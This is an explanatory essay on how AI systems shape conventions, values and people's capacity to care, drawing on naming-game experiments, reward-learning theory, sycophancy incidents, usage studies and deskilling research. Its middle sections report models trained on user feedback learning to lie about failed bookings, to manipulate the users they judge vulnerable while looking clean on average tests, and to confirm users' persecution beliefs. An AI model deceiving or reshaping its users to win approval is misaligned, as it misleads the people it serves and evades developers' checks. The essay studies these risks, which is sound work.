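| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, a moderate number hindered agreement, and a large majority of agents led to strong agreement on the agents' terms. The group with three agents settled on language about a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 settled on a list of triangles and squares. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three did, and had apparently adopted it because everyone else was using it.

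The pattern is very uncertain because each row of the table comes from a single group, which might happen on a good description early whatever its mix of people and machines. The statistical tests compare individual players, which overstates the evidence when players in the same group influence one another. In the group of eight agents and 16 people, similarity rose to 0.73 with a weaker model, so the proportions at which agents help or hinder agreement shouldn't be taken as general.

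### How a minority can tip a convention

A convention can change even if most people start out content with it. Suppose everyone in a group says A, except for a committed minority who always say B. People meet at random and want to match their partner, so they use whichever name came up most often in their last five meetings. If p is the committed share and x is the share of the whole group now using B, the share in the next stage is

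p + (1 − p) × f(x)

where f(x) is the chance that at least three of five partners used B. With a minority of 10%, fewer than one in a hundred of the others switch at first, and B levels off at about 11% of the group. With a minority of 25%, about one in ten switch. Their switching exposes others to B, whose share rises to 33%, then 40%, then 49%, and eventually to everyone. A small difference in the size of the minority therefore decides between almost no change and a complete one.

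This illustration is simplified, but people can behave similarly. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues ran a naming game with human groups and found a tipping point at about 25%. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with only language models. Usually 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, chose a letter from a list and scored points for matching. Each copy had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a population. Populations of all four models tested reached a shared convention, three of them within 15 rounds.

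The populations also developed preferences that a single copy didn't show. When one model, Llama 3.1, chose between Q and M with no memory of earlier rounds, it picked each about equally often. But failed matches affected the two letters differently. A copy that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. These asymmetries added up until the population favoured M. A developer who tested one copy at a time for bias could miss this.

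The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether it favoured the existing convention. Critics argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the models had already seen the game in their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective preferences and tipping points, which go beyond mere agreement between the models. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't make the models good stand-ins for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that populations of models often resemble human groups at the start of an experiment but not later. In games about a shared pot, for instance, the models' contributions didn't decline as people's do. Letting players punish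 one another usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them for four of the nine models that could be compared.

### From arbitrary names to values

In a naming game, nobody has a reason to prefer Q to M except that others use it. Values are different because people can think that one answer is better and hold to it even when that is difficult. Ines may go on visiting her father every evening even if all her friends visit theirs monthly. People on the other side of a question can be just as committed, whereas the majority in these experiments had no attachment to the old name. Outside the laboratory, people also spend time with relatives and friends who share their outlook, rather than meeting at random. This can protect a value from a majority elsewhere or help a new one take hold locally.

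In the game with abstract figures, when the researchers told the eight AI agents in a group of 24 to stick to their own descriptions, agreement fell by about 10% compared with ordinary agents. The stubborn agents gained influence over the ideas in the descriptions relative to the wording, but they didn't lead the group to a strong consensus. Such stubbornness might well provoke more resistance on a subject people care about.

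The findings on conventions probably apply best to habits that depend on what others do, such as how fast to answer messages or whether "I'll try" counts as a promise. If most of the AI assistants in Ines's office accept requests within a minute, Tomas may start saying yes straight away because a pause now looks rude. He might then make more promises than he can keep, even if he still believes that people should think before they promise.

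## How training for approval can reward changing people

If developers score an AI assistant on approval, its score can rise in two ways. The assistant may do more of what people already approve of, or people may come to approve of what it does. If a user, Ines, rates a week of the assistant's help 9 out of 10, her rating doesn't show which happened.

Training can reward a model for changing people even if no person or model intends it. A model's replies vary by chance, and training makes the highly rated variations more common. Suppose one way of talking about elderly parents leaves people a little easier to please. If training takes their later, higher ratings into account, that way of talking becomes more common, just as a clearer explanation of a tax form would. Similarly, a café that keeps its best-selling recipes can end up with saltier food and customers who find everything else bland,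 even though the cook never meant to change their tastes.

### Scoring a person who changes

Most training methods assume a fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which gives the points a system earns when it takes action a in situation s and situation s′ results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the points depend on the person as well. They write

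R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the situation, so an action that earns nothing from Ines in January might earn full marks in March. A system influences her, on their definition, if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. Good teachers influence their pupils in this sense, so the definition carries no blame.

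In an invented example, an assistant helps Ines for ten weeks, and she rates its help each week from 0 to 10. She cares about being with her father in the evenings, which is hard to arrange around her job. If the assistant helps her do this as well as it can, she gives it 5 every week, or 50 in total.

Alternatively, the assistant spends the first two weeks dwelling on how much she gives up for the evenings. She dislikes these conversations and rates both weeks 0. But afterwards she mainly wants her father's care to run smoothly, which an assistant can easily arrange, and she rates the other eight weeks 9 each, for a total of 2 × 0 + 8 × 9 = 72. By her original values, those eight weeks are worth 3 each, so the total would be 24.

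If each week is scored by the concerns Ines has that week, shifting her concerns scores 72 and leaving them alone scores 50. Carroll and colleagues call this rule real-time reward, and recommender systems that maximise clicks follow something close to it. The rule defers to the person living through the week, which sounds respectful, but it also rewards the assistant for making her easier to please and leaves out what she would have thought of that beforehand.

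If every week is scored by her initial concerns, serving her wins by 50 to 24. This "initial reward" rule protects her from the assistant's shift but also works against changes she has good reason to make. Suppose her father tells her in week four that he would rather watch football in the evenings and see her on Sundays. The rule still awards points for weekday evenings, so the assistant could earn more by talking her back into them. The rule can even push someone away from his original concerns. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

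Whether serving Ines or shifting her earns more also depends on the length of the plan. Over four weeks, serving her earns 20 points and shifting her earns 18, but over five weeks, serving earns 25 and shifting earns 27. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the person would give higher ratings on average after the change, then under real-time reward, changing them always earns more if the plan is long enough. Very short plans have a different problem, because a system that looks only at the next click will choose clickbait, even though it makes users trust the recommendations less later. YouTube explored longer plans partly for this reason.

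The researchers compare eight rules in all. The table applies them to Ines, assuming that her concerns would have stayed the same without the assistant and that serving those concerns doesn't change them.

| Whose judgment counts | Choice for Ines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each week (real-time reward) | Shift | Pays for making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end (final reward) | Shift | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
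| Hers at the start (initial reward) | Serve | Holds her to concerns she may rightly drop |
| Hers as it would have developed without the assistant | Serve | Gives up on helping her concerns improve |
| Hers in each week, if the assistant leaves her concerns as they would have been | Serve | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Hers this week, with no regard to later weeks | Serve | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
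| One set of concerns that the developers pick | Depends on the set | Somebody has to decide which concerns are right |
| Every set of concerns she could come to have | Possibly neither | May allow only doing nothing |

The last rule guards against harm to any possible version of Ines by letting the assistant do only what all of them would rate at least as good as having no assistant. But if the shifted Ines would rate weekly help with evening visits worse than no help, the assistant can't offer it to the Ines who wants it now. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

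They also point out that the same numbers could look good with a different story behind them. Perhaps Ines had been visiting out of guilt over something that wasn't her fault, her father found the visits tiring, and the two bad weeks were the hard part of successful therapy. Most people would then prefer the shift. Someone therefore has to make a moral judgment about whether an influence is acceptable, because the points aren't enough to determine it.

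These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not that it usually does. They also assume that the system knows exactly what the person cares about and how that would change. Real systems don't, but the assumption makes the conclusion stronger, because even a developer who knew all this about Ines still wouldn't know which version of her to serve.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn such strategies without being taught them. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who asked it for personal advice, political opinions or help with bookings. The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds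 of training, it learned harmful ways of getting good ratings. When a booking failed, for example, it might tell the user that it had succeeded, or suggest that the trip wasn't such a good idea. The second tactic resembles the shift in Ines's case, because the model weakens the user's desire for something it can't provide.

The training method only sampled replies at random and reinforced the popular ones, so the model didn't need a prior plan to deceive anyone. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to pick them out from details in their background and behaved properly with the rest. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but made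 little difference to the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler forms of influence.

The researchers designed situations in which influencing users would be rewarded, and simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to influence people through ordinary training, but it doesn't show how often this happens in products.

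### What users of real products reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

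The withdrawal solved the immediate problem. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch, but its account includes no measurements of sycophancy before or after the withdrawal. Anthropic halved sycophancy in relationship guidance, which is better evidence that companies can reduce it, though it covers only one kind of conversation.

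In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help someone who enjoys flattery and later regrets acting on it, but not Ines, who is more satisfied in week ten because the assistant has changed her. Denton and colleagues call reliance on satisfaction in the moment "alignment myopia" and want developers to aim for people's long-term well-being. That would protect Ines only if well-being meant more than what she reports after the change, and then someone would have to define it for her.

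Experiments with real people suggest that ratings can favour replies that change people's judgment. In the studies on apologising, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Users' ratings would therefore favour the replies that left them less willing to repair a conflict. This doesn't show that the change in judgment caused the higher ratings, since people may simply like hearing that they were right.

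Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in actual use. They ran automatic classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, and severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The users had mostly asked for these responses, with questions like "am I wrong" or "what should I say".

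In conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, ratings were well below average when users had sent a relative or partner a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. A later rating can therefore reflect Ines's regret about a message she sent, but is much less likely to reveal a false belief she now holds or, presumably, a concern she has lost.

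The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more open about their troubles. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Most of this evidence concerns flattery, which gives people something they already want. Ines's case is different because the assistant gains approval by changing what she wants. Researchers have produced this effect in simulations, but neither OpenAI's account nor the Claude data shows it in a deployed product. It would also be harder to detect, since complaints are one of the main ways companies find out about bad behaviour, and a person who has come to like the result won't complain.

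### When outputs return as training data

Suppose Ines picks up the word "boundaries" from a chatbot and uses it in a post on a forum for carers, and other carers adopt it. A developer later collects the forum's posts as training text, and the next model is slightly more likely to use the word in conversations about parents. Some of these carers may also rate chatbot replies and prefer the ones that sound like their forum. The chatbot's wording then returns as training data through both the text and the ratings, and the developer may take each as new evidence of how people think.

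A lot of text already passes through such a loop. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had gone through a language model, and that by late 2024 models had helped with about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. Both shares have probably risen since then.

They distinguish this social loop from "model collapse", a technical problem in which models trained indiscriminately on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original material. Another study they cite found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it. That wouldn't stop the social loop, because the carers also learn from one another, whether or not anyone retrains a model. But a phrase survives in the social loop only if people keep choosing it, and someone on the forum can object that "boundaries" makes her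 mother sound like a trespasser.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask where such a loop might end. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs dominates and persists while alternatives dwindle or vanish.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes her own imprecise measurements and also consults the AI, which pools what everyone believes. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as her own belief. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. If all of them hold the same amount of confidence, that confidence reaches the AI multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁ and returns to each person multiplied by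 λ₂. A full round trip therefore multiplies it by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is below 1, the echo dies away and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the result exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

That low threshold may be less alarming than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows. The people in the model also never talk to each other or suspect that they are hearing their own opinions. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer, and "How often should I visit my father?" may not have one. For values, the model is only an analogy, but a troubling one, because a group could become certain of a norm that few of its members would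 have reached alone.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents with opinions on four topics, including population decline, repeatedly consulted an AI authority that pooled their views. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. The agents were all copies of one small model, were told how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence. The simulation shows what lock-in could look like, but it provides little evidence about whether people would behave that way.

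The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of users' own messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety declined on all six of their measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two.

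The changes in trend at the version switches are suggestive, because most other influences on what people write about change gradually. But a new version might also attract more requests for certain tasks because it is better at them. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, let alone what they care about. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

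### Culture that depends less on people

In Qiu and colleagues' loop, every belief still has to pass through people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen as that becomes less true. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people may lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as competing to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to pass them on. This favoured customs that helped the people who followed them, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes. It also limited how much harm a custom could do, because a community ruined by it could no longer pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this protection was far from perfect, and plenty of cruel customs have lasted for centuries.

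AI systems can now produce stories and advice, influence which of them people see, and exchange messages with one another. A pattern could therefore spread because models reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in later training data. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. This example is weak evidence for the larger argument, because people did most of the spreading, the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from appearing.

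Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions now have better tools and a wider audience but little influence over the states where these peoples live. In the extreme outcome, culture changes too fast for people to follow, and an ideology that harms people can keep spreading because it no longer needs many human followers.

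Children learn the custom of sitting with a sick parent partly by watching their own parents do it. If most stories and advice about old age came from AI systems, the custom would depend less on people having practiced it. It might still survive, since the systems learned from people who valued it, but its survival would no longer be evidence that it helped families.

Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate step, in which people who use AI compete with people who don't before AI competes with people directly. If AI users work faster, what they produce may win even if it doesn't reflect their own values. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it develops the same argument rather than independently confirming it.

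*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been very fast since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so the objection is weak against the milder outcome. It is stronger against the extreme outcome, which requires AI to replace people in nearly every part of making and passing on culture.

### What works against the loop

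Competition between companies should help, because people who consult several models are less exposed to any one model's quirks. The benefit is smaller if the models share the same leanings, as those that Röttger and colleagues tested seemed to. Competition can also make matters worse if users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, because a company that makes its own less agreeable may lose them to a rival. OpenAI withdrew a version that its trial users had liked, which suggests that this pressure has limits.

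Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation, which could keep a single outlook from spreading to everyone, merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. They are right about that, but their formula also implies that the small ones are harder to lock. With one person and one assistant, N − 1 is 1, so λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1, which means that at least one of the two has to give the other's view more weight than its own. Most people probably don't trust a chatbot that much, but an assistant that defers heavily to its user could meet the condition even if the user is fairly sceptical. Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe look like this: users brought suspicions that someone was persecuting them, Claude confirmed the suspicions, and they grew over dozens of exchanges.

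Human disagreement is probably the strongest force against the loop, but the lock-in model leaves it out. People check facts, argue with friends and notice when advice turns out badly. Training on problems with checkable answers also corrects models without relying on anyone's opinion. Qiu and colleagues say it is still an open question how strong these forces are compared with the loop.

Checkable answers help little with values, where correction mostly has to come from other people. Ines's father can tell her that he misses her on Tuesdays, and her brother can tell her that she has changed. But neither of them rates the assistant, so their disappointment lowers its score only if it still bothers Ines when she rates it.

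## Whether reliance on AI weakens the ability to care

Her father's disappointment can lead Ines to correct herself only if it still bothers her. Some writers worry that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to care, even if the AI's advice is always good.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a related danger, "human enfeeblement". As machines take over more work, he argued, people may forget how to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". For example, a town that left its water supply to software for forty years might have nobody who could work the pumps. Russell thinks engineering alone won't prevent this, and wants a culture that prizes autonomy and ability.

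Rousse accepts the warning but thinks Russell has identified the wrong loss. Russell's passengers might not know how to steer and still be devoted to their grandchildren or their choir, while someone who kept all her skills could find nothing worth using them for. Rousse is more afraid of this loss of interest, which he describes in *Two AI Conferences and Eight Punk Shows* as losing the capacity "to be drawn out of ourselves by something that matters".

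### Four skills of care

Rousse treats care as a set of skills that people can cultivate, and names four of them.

Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something before working out its use, as people are when they fall in love. An assistant that planned every hour of Ines's Saturday around her known tastes would leave little room for this. But an assistant that summarised the weekly notes from her father's day centre could leave room for it by including a remark that he has been asking about his old accordion, which she might want to do something about even though nobody needs to.

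Rousse's examples of articulation, or putting a concern into words, include the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's phrase "emotional labor", which drew attention to the work of managing one's feelings in a service job. If an AI system uses a list of dates to write Ines's speech for her father's eightieth birthday, she never has to decide what she wants to say about him. The system could instead ask which story she would be sorry to leave out, and let her write the speech.

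Commitment under uncertainty is the willingness to stake oneself on a person or project without a guarantee. Ines can't know whether having her father move in would go well, or how living with him would change her. An assistant that gave the plan a 58% chance of success and recommended a care home might let her avoid taking a stand. A better one would help her see what she would be giving up and what she couldn't undo. Rousse also wants such systems to help people months later, when they decide whether to renew a commitment or let it go.

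The fourth skill is coordinating through requests and promises. If Ines's assistant finds a paid carer each time her brother cancels a weekend, he never has to explain himself to her. The assistant could instead point out that he has cancelled three times and suggest that she ring him.

Rousse adds that caring is never finished, because whatever a person cares about can always go better or worse. He concludes that people have to keep practising these skills, and that a system which always supplies the best option takes away their chances to do so. This is a serious danger only if caring is a skill that fades without practice, AI takes that practice away, and people don't find it elsewhere.

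### Whether caring is a skill

Articulation and coordination are clearly skills. People get better at saying what they mean and at repairing plans that have broken down, and some are much better at both than others. It is less clear that being moved by something is a skill. A pianist can usually play when she decides to, but nobody can decide to be moved by accordion music. Frankfurt thought that caring in general is largely outside our direct control in the same way.

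Some of the inclination to help others seems to need very little practice. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes Felix Warneken's finding that eighteen-month-olds spontaneously help an adult who is reaching for an object or trying to open a door with full hands. An inclination that appears so early may be hard to lose. But a nurse needs years to learn to notice that a patient has left his breakfast and to know what that means.

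Rousse's argument is therefore more convincing about how well people take care of things than about whether they care at all. Losing a skill could still weaken the concern behind it. A new father who can never settle his baby may start leaving that to others, spend less time with the child and feel less involved.

### What happens to skills after AI help

The best recent experiments on skill loss concern thinking and work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems. They told participants that their pay didn't depend on getting answers right and that they could skip any problem.

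In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers, so more of them remained in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used a test beforehand to avoid this problem. The AI group solved 71%, compared with 77% for the other group, a smaller gap than before, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the other group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

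How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may already have been more eager to learn.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people lose the chance to find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but participants may also have been annoyed at losing a tool they had just got used to. The researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

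*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises similar results from classrooms and programming. Secondary school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards than students without it. A tutoring version that guided students without giving them the answers largely prevented the harm. Programmers with access to AI also learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

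Other results are more mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help did not perform reliably better or worse without it than people who had never had help. Those who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better, though they may have been more thoughtful players to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

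Most of these studies show people failing to learn something, but Rousse's argument is about people losing an ability they already have. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. After AI assistance became routine at several centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections: the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance didn't significantly decline. It also notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way.

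None of these results measures caring. The skipped problems come closest, because persistence is part of keeping a commitment. But the participants had no stake in the fractions, and someone who skips a problem when solving it earns no extra pay may well sit up all night with a sick child. The answer to a fraction problem is also the same whoever solves it, whereas an apology is worth less if the person who owes it had no part in making it. People therefore have a reason to do some of the work of caring themselves, even when help is available.

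The philosopher Shannon Vallor has written for over a decade about "moral deskilling", in which technology leaves people fewer chances to practise moral attention and judgment. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), most work on the subject is still conceptual.

### Handing over value judgments

The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues shows how often people ask an AI system to make judgments about right and wrong for them. It used conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out those where such judgments were hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for several risks, including that the AI's values would replace the user's.

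In a mild case, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values but makes the final decision herself. In a moderate case, she regularly treats Claude as a judge, asking things like "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, she systematically hands over her moral judgment and might write "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic estimates that mild cases occur in about 1 in 70 conversations, moderate cases in 1 in 210 and severe cases in 1 in 2,100. Sharma and colleagues use a hundred million conversations a day as an illustration, and at that volume there would be nearly 50,000 severe cases a day.

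These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a model that always confused mild with moderate would do as well on this measure. The differences between topics are probably more reliable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software.

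In the more serious cases involving values, Claude often told the user what to do or judged someone it knew only from the user's account, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely disputed these judgments.

Asking for a verdict doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to reach one. People have long asked friends and priests whether they were in the wrong, and describing a quarrel to anyone takes some articulation. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is necessarily harmful. In their view, a sailor who has GPS is no worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. They are concerned about the loss of a skill when it was part of seeing a situation accurately, sensing what matters or acting on it. All four of Rousse's skills would qualify. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't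 tell whether anyone's judgment had got worse over time.

The researchers found no conversation in the main sample in which a user had visibly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Users' ratings are also inconclusive. Users tended to like conversations that put their values at risk, but gave far fewer thumbs-up than average to those where the harm seemed to have happened. These low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of harm.

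The same study looked for people who seemed unable to manage without Claude. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence, with questions like "should I shower or eat first". This may not be Rousse's enfeeblement. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, so reliance on AI may have followed from isolation. Some people also find it hard to plan a morning because of a disability, and asking what to do first may enable them to go out and see a friend.

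### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied something closer to caring about people. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral chatbot, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

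People who used the agreeing chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. They didn't spend less time with others, which is evidence against a general withdrawal from social life, at least within three weeks.

A shorter experiment with 592 people shows how people might lose a chance to practise. After one conversation with the agreeing chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. But if Ines feels on Sunday night that she has talked enough about the weekends, she may not ring her brother, and then he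 won't get the chance to explain why he keeps cancelling.

In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, the agreeing chatbot didn't lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on apologising compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot. The newer result suggests that an agreeing chatbot may do less damage than that comparison implied, though blame and willingness to apologise aren't the same thing.

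People can become less satisfied with others without caring less about them. Ines may find an evening with her father tiring and unrewarding and still go back on Thursday. The study is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how other relationships feel, but it didn't measure whether participants did less for anyone. It also compared one kind of chatbot with another, so the drop in satisfaction is evidence about flattery more than about relying on AI in general.

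### Where the freed time goes

Even if AI takes away some occasions for caring, people may use the time it saves to care in other ways. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that Claude conducted with 80,508 of its users in December 2025. About 11% mainly wanted AI to free up time for family, friends or leisure, and many who first talked about productivity turned out to want something similar. An office worker in Colombia cooked with her mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. After AI took over much of the documentation for a healthcare worker in the United States, she had more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to families.

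Others gained the confidence to try something. A lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare and mathematics since school read fifteen pages of *Hamlet* and went back to trigonometry. A man in Chile who had run a butcher's shop for more than twenty years, and had barely touched a computer, started a new venture and said seeing it help people increasingly motivated him. Both cases look like commitment under uncertainty, with AI making the first step easier.

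One user in South Korea described talking to Claude during a strained period with a friend, because Claude understood so well, and losing the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," the user told Claude.

These stories show that both outcomes happen, but not which is more common. Claude interviewed volunteers who already used it, and nobody checked how they spent their time. An employer may also fill a saved hour with more work, so the employee can't spend it with family.

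Christian draws a deeper reason for doubt from Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", in which a family lives in a house that does everything for them. The father removes the machine that paints pictures so that his son will learn to paint, but the boy says he only wants to "look and listen and smell". Free time is little use to someone who no longer wants to do anything with it. A story can't show that this would happen to real people, but it illustrates why the hopeful view depends on people's interests surviving while machines do the work.

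Commitments probably survive best when someone else expects them to be kept. The Colombian worker's mother would have wanted company whether or not her daughter had an AI system, and a child at the school gate will complain if nobody comes, but nobody complains if a boy doesn't paint. If Rousse is right, reliance on AI may therefore threaten private projects sooner than close relationships, and people who live alone more than people with families. None of the studies described here tested this.

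### Caregiving that builds independence

Parents and teachers face a similar problem, since they have to help people without making them helpless. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues, in Rousse's summary, that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to decide and act for themselves rather than aiming at a fixed result.

Adopting someone else's goals is part of caring for them, and Christian traces how AI training has brought systems closer to this in stages. Early systems earned points under rules that a designer set. Later ones inferred a person's goals from what she did. Training on human feedback lets a system learn even from people who couldn't have produced a good answer themselves.

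Christian thinks two parts of good care are still missing, which are helping people to care for one another and helping them to stop needing care. He illustrates the first with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine feeds, houses and medicates everyone in separate rooms. When a son asks his mother to visit in person, she comes only briefly and offers little sympathy. She has never needed to learn how to comfort anyone, because the Machine meets so many needs.

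Caregivers also sometimes refuse a request, and Christian considers several possible justifications, including the gratitude of the person's future self, her higher purposes and her objective well-being. All of these are easier to accept as reasons to stop a toddler with a fork near an electrical socket than as reasons to refuse Ines. If a chatbot refused to draft her letter because writing it would be good for her, it would be treating her as a student when she had only asked for help with a task. It could reasonably ask once whether she wanted to try writing the letter herself.

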